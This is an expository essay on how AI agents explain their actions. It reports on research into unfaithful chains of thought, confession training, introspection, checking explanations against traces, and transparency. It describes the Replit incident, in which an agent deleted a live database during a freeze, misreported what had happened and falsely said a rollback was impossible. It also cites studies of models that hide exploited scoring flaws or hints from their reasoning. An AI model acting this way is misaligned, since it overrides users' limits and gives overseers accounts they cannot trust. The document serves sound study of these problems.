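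Some lies might serve the person who hears them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, argue that an AI system that models people's minds could manipulate them for some greater good. Such manipulation could arise from an attempt to cooperate, or designers could deliberately build it in, without any malice or badly specified goal. They asked people about such behaviour in a thought experiment on teamwork. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) quotes Kambhampati's summary that participants were open to deception for the greater good, "especially for a robotic teammate". Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with doctors who keep bad news from patients. Kambhampati says the doctors' rationale is that the news could demoralise patients and slow their recovery.

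This is weak support for letting agents lie in explanations. Someone who judges a lie in a thought experiment can see what it is for, but the commander can't see that the door is clear. If he knows that the robot sometimes lies for his benefit, he also can't tell which of its other statements to rely on. Unlike many other helpful statements, explanations are also meant to let people check the agent's decisions. If the robot has misjudged what is good for the rescue, a false explanation hides the mistake from the person best placed to correct it. To avoid overloading him, the robot can give a shorter true answer, such as "All three short routes are blocked", and show the details on request.

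Requiring corrections to agree with the planner's model rules out deliberate lies but not honest errors, since the robot's map may also be wrong. Language-model agents usually have no such model to check an explanation against. A language model writing to satisfy a novice may give whichever reason sounds most familiar, without any intent to deceive. Designers can reduce this risk by establishing the facts from the trace before giving the language model any information about the asker. The asker's knowledge can then determine which of those facts the explanation includes and how it words them, and a separate check can reject any reason that wasn't among them.

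## Whether the explanation is true

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database, and its user, Jason Lemkin, asked it what had happened. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. According to SaaStr, he had spent nine days building an app with the agent, and the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. He had also declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission.

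80 Level quotes the agent as first saying that the database now appeared empty and that something must have cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin then asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, called this a catastrophic failure, and later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It rated the damage 95 out of 100 and told him that he could not get the data back.

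| What the agent wrote | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Something cleared the data after the last login | Misleading, because it left out the agent's own part |
| The agent deleted live data | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
| It had instructions not to make changes | Lemkin says he gave them repeatedly |
| It had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible | False, because the rollback worked |
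| It ran the command because it "panicked" | Unconfirmed |

Lemkin could have lost the data because of the agent's false statement about the rollback. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post saying that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. SaaStr describes the agent's statement as deception, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. An agent without that documentation could easily make a false statement about backups without trying to deceive anyone.

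In the agent's story about panic, the data seemed to be missing before the agent ran the command that supposedly deleted it. The agent wrote that it saw an empty database, panicked, and ran a command that updates the database's structure, which it thought was safe because another tool had reported no changes. The agent may have misread the database at first, or an earlier command may have done the damage. We can't tell which happened from the agent's apology, but a log of the commands could show it. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him instead of relying on it.

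### Three standards

An explanation like "I panicked" can be judged by three standards:

- It is plausible to the asker if it makes sense given what they know. People do destructive things in a panic, so this one is plausible.
- It is faithful to the trace if it matches the recorded actions, observations and written reasoning. The trace could show whether the agent ran that command and what it had read just before.
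- It is faithful to the internal computation if it matches the processes inside the model that produced the behaviour. To show this, someone would have to find a state in the network that worked like panic, and show that the agent would not have run the command without it.

An explanation can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a trace includes the model's written reasoning, so a summary can match the trace perfectly and still repeat a false reason from it. Which standard matters depends on the decision. Lemkin needed only the trace to find out what had happened to his data, but he would have needed to know the cause to predict whether the agent would do it again.

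### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that a language model's explanations of its own behaviour are worthless as evidence:

1. When someone asks a language model why it did something, the model generates new text.
2. Nothing forces that text to draw on what caused the act.
3. The text is therefore no evidence of the cause.

The first premise is true of any answer given after the event. Language models learn from text written by people, and people write things like "I panicked" after destroying a database. But the model generates its answer from the earlier conversation, so it can at least report what the trace contains. It can also use the internal states it computes while processing that conversation, which may hold information that the text doesn't. A different model asked to explain the same trace has only the text.

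A chain of thought that the model writes before it acts can influence the action, unlike an explanation written afterward, but it may still omit what mattered most.

The second premise describes most training fairly well. Most training rewards answers that human or automatic graders approve of, and these graders can seldom check what happened inside the model, so a plausible reason may earn as much reward as the true one. But developers can change what they reward, and OpenAI has tried this.

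Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A stranger doesn't have to give you correct directions, but the directions are still evidence of where the station is. Whether a model's explanations are evidence of its reasons depends on how often they are right, which researchers can test in several ways.

### Causes that models don't mention

The cause of a model's answer is usually unknown, but researchers can plant one and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for it in their written reasoning. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks.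 The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

Those models are now old and weren't trained to reason at length. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran similar tests on two newer models that write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

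In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of its chains of thought. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning to find out whether it is cheating could therefore miss it.

The hints were easy to use, however. A model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, so the hint doesn't need to appear in its reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing to use them. The models' reasoning then nearly always showed that they had used the hint.

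These results suggest that a chain of thought is better evidence of some of an agent's reasons than of others. If the travel agent compares baggage fees, connection times and fares across ten flights, it will probably have to write much of the comparison down. But it can favour whichever hotel comes first in the search results without writing anything about it.

A more direct test is to look inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimated the size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

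The model's description is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but the model didn't work out the sum that way. It probably learned to explain addition from text written for people and learned to add through a separate process during training. The example shows that a model can do a task correctly and still explain it wrongly, even with no reason to hide anything. It doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers also traced the computation in a simplified replacement for the model, which may miss some of what the original does.

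### What models can report about themselves

Other experiments have found that models have some access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model's network, added that pattern during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The conversation contained no clue, so a model that named the concept straight away must have got it from its internal state. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and position. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

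Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent why it acted. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for writing it.

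This is evidence against the strongest form of scepticism, because it suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either case, and once it accepted the word as its own, it made up a reason for choosing it.

In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiments on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This limits how useful introspection is for explanation. An agent that could report only that something odd had influenced it might prompt an investigation, but it couldn't tell the investigator what to look for.

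Models may be better at reporting the preferences behind their choices. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays by weighting their features in a particular way. They picked the weights at random and never told the model what they were. When they asked the model how much each feature mattered to it, its answers correlated with the true weights. Further training on accurate self-reports improved the answers, including for choices the training had not covered.

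A similar ability would help the travel agent report whether it gave more weight to price or journey time. However, most causes of an agent's behaviour are much more complex than a few numerical weights that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to give models an incentive to admit their own misconduct in reports called confessions. According to MIT Technology Review, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, a model's confession describes its work on a task and usually admits anything it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers the user, then writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the original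 answer.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases and failed to confess in 4.4%, it would have left 44% of its violations unconfessed. The share of violations that a model confesses to is therefore a better guide to how far to trust it when it reports none. The researchers also describe the improvement from training as modest.

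A confession mainly covers what the model did, which is easier to check than why it did it. In the Replit agent's apology, "I deleted the database without permission" was correct, and Lemkin could confirm it without relying on the agent. "Because I panicked" would have helped to predict the agent's behaviour, but there was no evidence for it. Rewarding a model for honest confessions could greatly improve its accounts of what it did without improving its accounts of why, because graders can check an admission against the trace but usually have nothing to check a motive against.

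### Predicting behaviour from explanations

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. If an agent says it chose a flight because it was cheap, it should choose differently when the price rises. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made decisions about health, business and ethics and explained them. Another language model then predicted what each would decide in altered versions of the case, with and without seeing the explanation.

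They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. Self-explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, depending on the model. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that can't be worked out as easily from outside.

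This is the best evidence that self-explanations are worth asking for, because it comes from recent models and from ordinary decisions instead of planted hints. But most of the predictor's errors remained, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading. An explanation can also help predict a model's answer without correctly describing how the model reached it. For example, "I add the tens and carry the 1" correctly predicts that the model will answer 95, although it doesn't describe how the model got there. The tests also covered only single decisions, and an explanation of a run with dozens of tool calls has many more places to go wrong.

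An agent's explanation of its own action can't settle what caused the action, but an investigator can use it to decide what to test. If an AI travel agent says it cancelled the old booking before making a new one because the airline forbids two bookings, an engineer can remove that rule from the input and rerun the agent several times. If the agent cancels first just as often, the explanation was probably wrong.

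### Checking an explanation against the trace

An explanation taken from the trace doesn't depend on introspection. Vineis and colleagues build such explanations by taking each requirement in the user's goal and comparing what the agent did about it with the evidence the agent had.

At each step, a language model looks at the agent's next action to judge which requirements the agent treated as met, since an agent that goes on to book a flight presumably thinks it has the right date. It also looks for evidence, and must cite the exact place in the trace that supports each of its judgements. Ordinary code then rejects any judgement whose citation is missing or of the wrong kind. Evidence can be internal, meaning something that the agent wrote itself, or external, meaning something that a tool returned. Code combines the three yes-or-no answers into one of eight labels:

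| Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

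The agent's behaviour agrees with the evidence in the first four rows but not in the last four. Finally, a language model turns the labelled report into prose without seeing the original trace, so it has less opportunity to invent reasons.

The earlier example of the purchasing agent shows a problem with the second label, "self grounded". The agent received an empty reply from one supplier, wrote "Alder has no offer", and ordered lamps from Birch. It acted as if it had met the requirement to find the cheapest approved supplier, and its own note supported that, but the tools had returned only one price. The label would be "self grounded", which counts as agreement even though the agent's note was the mistake. Readers of such a report should treat this label as a warning whenever the requirement concerns a fact about the world.

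Vineis and colleagues tried the method on 548 traces. Three agents had each answered the same 116 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and two of them had also answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. For 32 of these traces, a person filled in the same kind of report by hand. The score is the share of entries in the person's report that the program got completely right. A run with five steps and four requirements at each step has 20 entries, so a program that got 16 right would score 0.8.

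On this test, the method scored 0.816, compared with 0.061 for a language model that had to fill in the whole report at once. Under the strict marking, 74% of that model's reports scored zero, and none of the method's did. But the people followed the method's own scheme of requirements and labels, so the score doesn't show that this scheme is the best way to describe a run.

The comparison of prose explanations is easier to interpret because it concerns what a user would read. People rejected 46% of the narratives from direct prompting as unfaithful to the trace. They rated the overall quality of only 22% of the direct-prompting narratives positively, compared with 97% of those from the full method. Direct prompting also produced no narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts, mostly on long or complicated runs. The quality ratings exclude these failures, so they probably make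 direct prompting look better than it is.

Vineis and colleagues also gave the prose writer the inaccurate reports from direct prompting. People judged 90% of the resulting narratives to be faithful to those reports, but only 48% to contain all the essential information about the run. Anyone who checks an explanation against an intermediate summary therefore also needs to know that the summary has been checked against the trace.

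### Automated judges

Companies that run thousands of agents can't have people check every explanation, so they may want a language model to do it. Vineis and colleagues compared one such judge with people on the same narratives. The model was far more lenient about overall quality, approving 83% of the directly prompted narratives, while people approved 22%. It identified only 3 of the 18 narratives that people had rated poorly. A judge like this would approve most of the explanations that users should reject.

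The same judge was stricter than people about faithfulness. It accepted 26% of the directly prompted narratives, while people accepted 48%. However, people compared each narrative with the original trace, and the judge compared it with the structured report from the full method. Across all three kinds of narrative, the judge rejected 14 of the 16 that people considered unfaithful, but also about 20 of the 70 that people accepted. It could therefore help choose which explanations a person should check, if it has an accurate report to compare them with.

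The study's results may not carry over to every agent. A request like "sort out my trip" is harder to split into requirements than a question with a definite answer. A person checked only 32 traces, which came from 12 questions. The method also does not reveal the model's internal computation. An agent might find both suppliers' prices, order from the cheaper one, and be labeled "fully grounded", even though it chose that supplier because its name came first. To detect this, someone would have to swap the order of the names and run the agent again.

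### Questions that assume the agent was right

The wording of a request can also lead to a false explanation. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studied an agent that tracked German electricity demand and raised or lowered generation. At each step, a separate language model received the agent's estimates and had to explain in one sentence why the agent had chosen its action. The researchers picked 20 cases in which they considered the action wrong and presented each action as the agent's deliberate choice.

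| Model writing the explanation | Wrong actions it justified |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 |

The explanations usually quoted the figures correctly, so checking the numbers would not have revealed the errors. The errors were in presenting the action as a way to save money, smooth out demand or follow the forecast. The language model was never given the scores the agent used to rank its actions, so it had no good basis for attributing any of these motives to the agent.

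The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. The models were older, and the researchers didn't record how they had picked the 20 cases. They counted an action as wrong if demand then moved in the opposite direction and the agent's planner had ranked an opposite action higher. The agent couldn't have known how demand would move, and it is puzzling that an agent supposed to take its highest-ranked action had ranked another one higher. Asking why the agent chose an action also presupposes that there was a reason. Raval and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent's information justified the action, with an instruction to flag it if not, but they didn't test this wording.

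In another test, they added 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten steps, which eventually shifted the agent's estimate by 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from that period mentioned anything suspicious. According to one, the agent had increased generation because demand was above the forecast. That may have been a true explanation of the action, just as the coffee agent's mistaken belief about Ann helped explain its trip to the kitchen. But an operator can mistake a true account of the agent's reasons for confirmation that its information is correct. The shift was under 1% of the grid's capacity, though, so a simple alarm might have missed it too.

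### Asking can change the choice

So far, the action has been fixed before anyone asks about it. If the request for an explanation comes with the task, it can affect what the model chooses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 language models on choices between pairs of gambles. One option might offer a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, which is worth $70 on average. The models had to give their choice alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a short mathematical reason. The study compared their choices with those of an ideal player who always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

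Asking for an explanation changed the choices of conversational models more than those of models trained for mathematical reasoning. For most models, giving a one-sentence reason brought the choices closer to the ideal player's, but giving a mathematical reason often moved them away again. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from the ideal. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the models that hardly changed. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so we can't tell from it how large the effect would be in a booking agent.

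Ge and colleagues also didn't separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. When the model writes the reason first, it uses that reason as input when it chooses, much as it uses a chain of thought. A reason written after the choice can't affect it, but the instruction to give a reason can, because the model reads the instruction before choosing.

This creates a problem for testing. If engineers add "explain each booking" to the travel agent's instructions during a trial and remove it when customers start using the agent, the explanations they collected may accurately describe an agent that behaves differently from the one they released. They can check by running the same tasks with and without the instruction and comparing the bookings. They could also leave the instruction out and question a copy of the agent after each run, which can't change what the agent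 has already done. The copy would be explaining the bookings after the fact, so the engineers would still need to test the reasons it gives by changing the input and running the agent again.

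## Explanation on request and transparency in general

People can learn a lot about an agent without asking it anything. The traveller can watch her booking agent work on the screen, her employer may be able to open its log, and the developer of the model may publish test results or study the network's internals. Transparency means that such information is available to people outside the system, whether or not anyone has asked for it. An explanation answers someone's question about why the agent acted, and a company can provide one without the other.

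Researchers use the word "transparency" inconsistently. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that some treat it as something a system provides and others as its operator's understanding. The first meaning is more useful, because a company can publish a complete log that nobody can follow.

### Legible, predictable and interpretable agents

Interpretability is how far people can understand the computation inside a model. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people use the word interchangeably with "explainability". However, researchers can understand part of a computation that the model itself explains wrongly. For example, they partly worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, but the model's own explanation of its method was false.

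Other terms describe how an agent's behaviour looks to someone watching it. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, surveyed research on planning and robotics that used these terms in conflicting ways, and proposed a definition for each:

- Legible behaviour reduces the number of goals the agent might have.
- Predictable behaviour reduces the number of ways the agent might continue, given its goal.
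- Explicable behaviour is close to what the observer expects from an agent with that goal.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses legibility and predictability as probabilities. Let τ be the agent's actions so far, g its real goal, τ′ the rest of its actions, and H the observer's model of the agent. Legible behaviour maximises P(g | τ), and predictable behaviour maximises P(τ′ | τ, H). Explicability is measured by the distance from the agent's plan to the nearest plan the observer expected.

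Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a grid and can't go backwards. It has three possible destinations, which an observer considers equally likely. If its first move suits all three, P(g | τ) stays at 1/3, but if the move suits only one, P(g | τ) rises to 1 and the goal is clear. Even when the observer already knows the destination, two equally short routes may remain after the first move. Both are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take.

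A third robot takes a detour because its arm might hit a wall. The detour looks foolish to an observer who hasn't thought about the arm. If the robot can't safely take the route people expect, it can make its behaviour understandable only by communicating.

The table applies the main terms to the booking agent. In each row, the agent's action has one property and lacks the others.

| Property | What happens | Why the other properties are missing |
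|---|---|---|
| Explained | The agent cancels a ticket without warning and gives the true reason when the traveller asks | She couldn't tell its aim or next step from the cancellation, she has no log to open, and nobody has studied the network |
| Transparent | The agent cancels a ticket, and the cancellation appears in a log she can open | The log gives no reason, aim or next step |
| Interpretable | The agent skips a flight, and researchers privately trace the computation that made it do so | They tell nobody, and the skip doesn't reveal what the agent wants or will do next |
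| Legible | The agent opens the airline's refund form | It clearly wants a refund, but it might fill in the form, read the rules or phone the airline next |
| Predictable | The agent reloads the airline's page every ten minutes | She correctly expects another reload, but she thinks it is checking for delays when it is waiting for a lower fare |

Legibility and predictability help most while the agent is working, especially if someone is working alongside it. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Anca Dragan and others in which legible movement was better for collaboration than merely predictable movement. After the task, people can usually tell the agent's goal from the result, so records and explanations become more useful.

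These ideas come from research on robots that people can see. A language-model agent does much of its work out of sight, in calls to software tools, so its legibility depends on what the screen displays. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that an agent can remain explicable by hiding its unexpected actions. An agent that appears to behave normally may therefore have done something surprising that only a log would reveal.

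### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what an agent's display should tell its operator. They wrote it for the US Army Research Laboratory and based it partly on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive what is around them, understand it, and project what will happen next. The model has three corresponding levels of information, which the booking agent could provide as follows:

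- Level 1 covers the agent's state, goals and proposed actions: "I'm moving your flight to Friday, and I'm about to cancel the old ticket."
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered: "This airline doesn't allow two bookings for one passenger."
- Level 3 covers what it expects, including the chance of failure: "I should find a seat within minutes, but only two flights had any this morning."

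Endsley's levels of awareness each build on the one below. Chen and colleagues don't treat their own levels as cumulative, because an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. In the traveller's case, level 3 would have been the most valuable, because it would have warned her, while she could still object, that she might end up without a ticket.

Wright and colleagues tested the effects of an agent giving its reasons unasked. Sixty people each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city on three missions, while also watching for enemies. An agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes per mission, two of them wrong. Participants also received text messages from a commander, some of which showed that a suggestion was wrong. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20, which differed only in what RoboLeader's messages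 contained.

| Content of the message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested change only | 3.25 | 14.1 |
| Suggested change and reason, such as "dense fog ahead" | 1.14 | 15.7 |
| Suggested change, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 14.7 |

People who saw a reason accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as people who didn't. The reason probably helped because they could check it against the commander's messages. Adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think this made the messages ambiguous, and it is hard to know how to respond to an hour-old report of fog.

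The differences in correct decisions overall were smaller and not statistically significant. The figure of 1.14 can't be the average of 20 whole-number scores, so it probably reflects some adjustment to the data. In a second experiment, participants could also see possible dangers on the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then made little difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions, which suggests that reasons help most when people have little other information.

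More information has worked better in other studies. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had people choose between two plans that an agent recommended for a group of unmanned vehicles. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. People performed better as the agent gave more information, without slower responses or a heavier workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review, reports that people in a modified repeat of the study again performed best with the most information but took longer to respond. Reading takes time, so designers should include only information that people can act on.

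### Information given unasked and on request

Wright and colleagues describe a scale of automation in which a highly automated system acts and then tells the person what it did. One level higher, it tells the person only if asked, and at the level above that, only if it decides to. A person supervising such a system is less likely to notice a mistake unless she already suspects one.

Information that an agent volunteers can reach people who don't know there is anything to ask about. When the office manager's purchasing agent reported that it had "ordered from the cheapest available supplier", she had no reason to ask about the supplier that never gave a quote. If the agent had added "I received only one quote", she could have asked why before the deadline for cancelling the order.

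An unrequested explanation takes up the attention of everyone who receives it, including people who don't need it. An explanation on request can be shorter, because the question shows what the asker wants to know. A reasonable compromise is to volunteer facts that could change what the person does next, such as a missing quote or an approaching deadline, and to provide the rest on request.

Giving reasons early also lets people correct them. In an example from the 2018 review, an agent tells its operator that a plan takes three constraints into account. The operator, who has information the agent lacks, tells it to ignore one of the constraints. A traveller who learns that her agent has excluded every connection under an hour could tell it that she has only hand luggage and can change planes quickly. If the agent had shown only its chosen flight, she might never have known about the flights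 with shorter connections.

### Agentic interpretability

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining both approaches in a conversation. In "agentic interpretability", a language model helps someone understand it over several turns. It keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and chooses its next explanation accordingly. It may also offer clarifications or suggest topics without being asked. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which study the network's internal parts.

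One of their hypothetical examples is a chess coach. Other researchers have already taught grandmasters chess concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. A coach that could hold a conversation might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then choose puzzles that introduce an unfamiliar concept in small steps, and the player could ask questions along the way. Someone writing a single explanation without knowing the player would have to guess what to include.

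Zhu and colleagues object that the person's questions become part of the method, so two people who ask different questions may get different accounts. This makes it hard to reproduce a finding, compare two systems fairly, or isolate what caused a behaviour. Kim and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this, describing people as "entangled" in the method and accepting that this makes reproducibility and controlled comparisons exceptionally difficult.

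How much this matters depends on the purpose of the conversation. Two students can learn the same chess concept through different lessons, and a teacher can test them on new positions. But an investigation's findings shouldn't depend on who asks the questions. Suppose one investigator suspects the purchasing agent favours a supplier, and another suspects a faulty tool. If the model adapts its answers to what each seems to believe, both may find their suspicions confirmed. Kim and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a model's representation of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways.

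One proposal is to end the conversation with a written report, like the minutes of a meeting, which others can read and criticise. The report would preserve what the model told one person but wouldn't show whether it would have told someone else the same thing. To check that, investigators could put their questions to several copies of the model in different orders and compare the facts in the reports.

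Kim and colleagues recommend inspective methods for high-stakes cases, particularly if a model might be deceptive. They also imagine combining these methods with the model's own explanations: researchers would change parts of the network while the model explained the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. The idea is attractive, but their paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test it.

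### Whether an open trace is enough

Even when the entire execution trace is open, agents still need to explain their actions, because few people can get an answer from a trace alone. Traces are still worth keeping and opening to people who can use them, because a trace is recorded at the time of the action, doesn't change to suit the reader, and lets readers draw their own conclusions.

The first obstacle is length. Vineis and colleagues reported 250,000 tokens for a long trace and its instructions. That is very roughly 190,000 words, or over twelve hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A traveller deciding whether to complain about a cancelled ticket won't read for that long.

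Even an expert with enough time has to interpret what she reads. Zhu and colleagues imagine an investigator who has a map of the image regions that influenced one component, a record of which words another component weighted heavily, and a log of tool calls. These have no common scale, so she can't easily tell whether the agent failed because it misread an image or because it chose the wrong tool. The delay between an error and the failure it causes makes this harder. If the system serves many users at once, she also has to work out which log entries belong to which request.

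The trace may also leave out the cause. The purchasing agent's trace didn't show the five-second limit, and a habit of choosing the first hotel in a list may not appear in any log.

### Whether an explanation is enough

It is risky for a company to skip detailed records because it explains its agent's actions well, despite the opposite argument that explanations are enough because people want answers. Without a record, a user can only believe or ignore a story like the Replit agent's about panicking.

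An explanation also covers only what someone asked about. After hearing why the agent bought one batch of lamps, an auditor may want to know how many other orders it placed after getting only one quote. She can't learn that from the explanation she already has, and if the company has deleted its logs, she can't find out by asking again.

Zhu and colleagues write that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning, intermediate states or messages between agents. They cite two papers, but one is Kim and colleagues' proposal for agentic interpretability, not a survey of deployed systems. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

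Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a standard record that could support both explanation and later checking. They call it the Minimal Explanation Packet and intend it to follow an agent from its design specifications to the outcome of its work, with integrity checks along the way. Their survey also lists seven things about an agent that people may need to see. A packet for the lamp order could use that list as follows:

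| What people may need to see | Possible entry for the lamp order |
|---|---|
| Intent | Buy 50 lamps from the cheapest approved supplier that can deliver by Friday |
| Beliefs | Alder has no offer |
| Plan | Get both quotes, then order |
| Memory or state | One quote received, from Birch |
| Tool inputs and outputs | Request to Alder; empty list after five seconds |
| Policies | Consult the manager after an error; get two quotes for orders over £1,000 |
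| Outcome | Ordered from Birch for £1,450 |

Someone can find the mistake by comparing the second row with the fifth. The manager, the developer and the auditor could all get answers from this one record, though the belief recorded in it would still be a self-report.

If the company keeps only a minimal packet, it may discard details that a later investigation needs, because designers have to decide in advance what the packet includes and can't foresee every question. The packet works better as an index to a fuller log than as a replacement for it, although the company may have good reasons to delete some of that log, particularly personal data.

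### What a company may withhold

Neither transparency nor a right to an explanation means that everyone should see everything. In the table, the operator is the company that runs the agent and gives it standing instructions.

| Information | Reason to withhold it | Who may still need it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | It may repeat confidential text or include guesses that the agent later dropped | Developers and investigators |
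| Operator instructions | They may contain commercial terms | Auditors, and a user if an instruction worked against her |
| Personal data | It may concern other customers | The people it concerns, and authorities entitled to see it |
| Security details | They may help an attacker get past a check | Security staff and certifiers |

A company can often answer the question without revealing sensitive information. If the booking agent rejected a payment because a fraud check failed, the company can tell the traveller so and give her someone to contact, without revealing which pattern triggered the check. It can also explain that a flight was full without naming the other passengers. Raw reasoning is harder to divide up, because a reader can't always tell which sentences mattered. For most users, a summary that someone has checked against the raw reasoning is safer and more useful than the reasoning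 itself.

Withholding a reason is different from giving a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues survey research that makes a similar distinction for agents that hide their goals from an adversary. Such an agent can act so that several goals remain likely, which leaves the adversary uncertain, or it can make a decoy goal look more likely than the real one, which makes the adversary confident in the wrong goal.

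Suppose the operator has told the booking agent to favour a partner airline. If the agent tells the traveller "I can't share how I rank airlines", she knows that something is missing and can compare fares herself. Saying "I chose the best flight for you" would give her a false reason not to compare them. If the instruction made her pay more, even refusing to explain the ranking is unfair to her, because she needs to know that the agent was not choosing solely in her interest. The operator can tell her that without revealing its contract with the airline.

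Refusals can also reveal the information they are meant to protect. If an agent declines to discuss its instructions only when they favour a partner, anyone can infer from a refusal that they do. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a stricter kind of hidden plan that avoids this problem because the agent behaves identically whichever goal it has. An agent can apply the same principle by giving the same refusal to every question of a certain type, whatever the true answer is, though it will then sometimes withhold a harmless answer.

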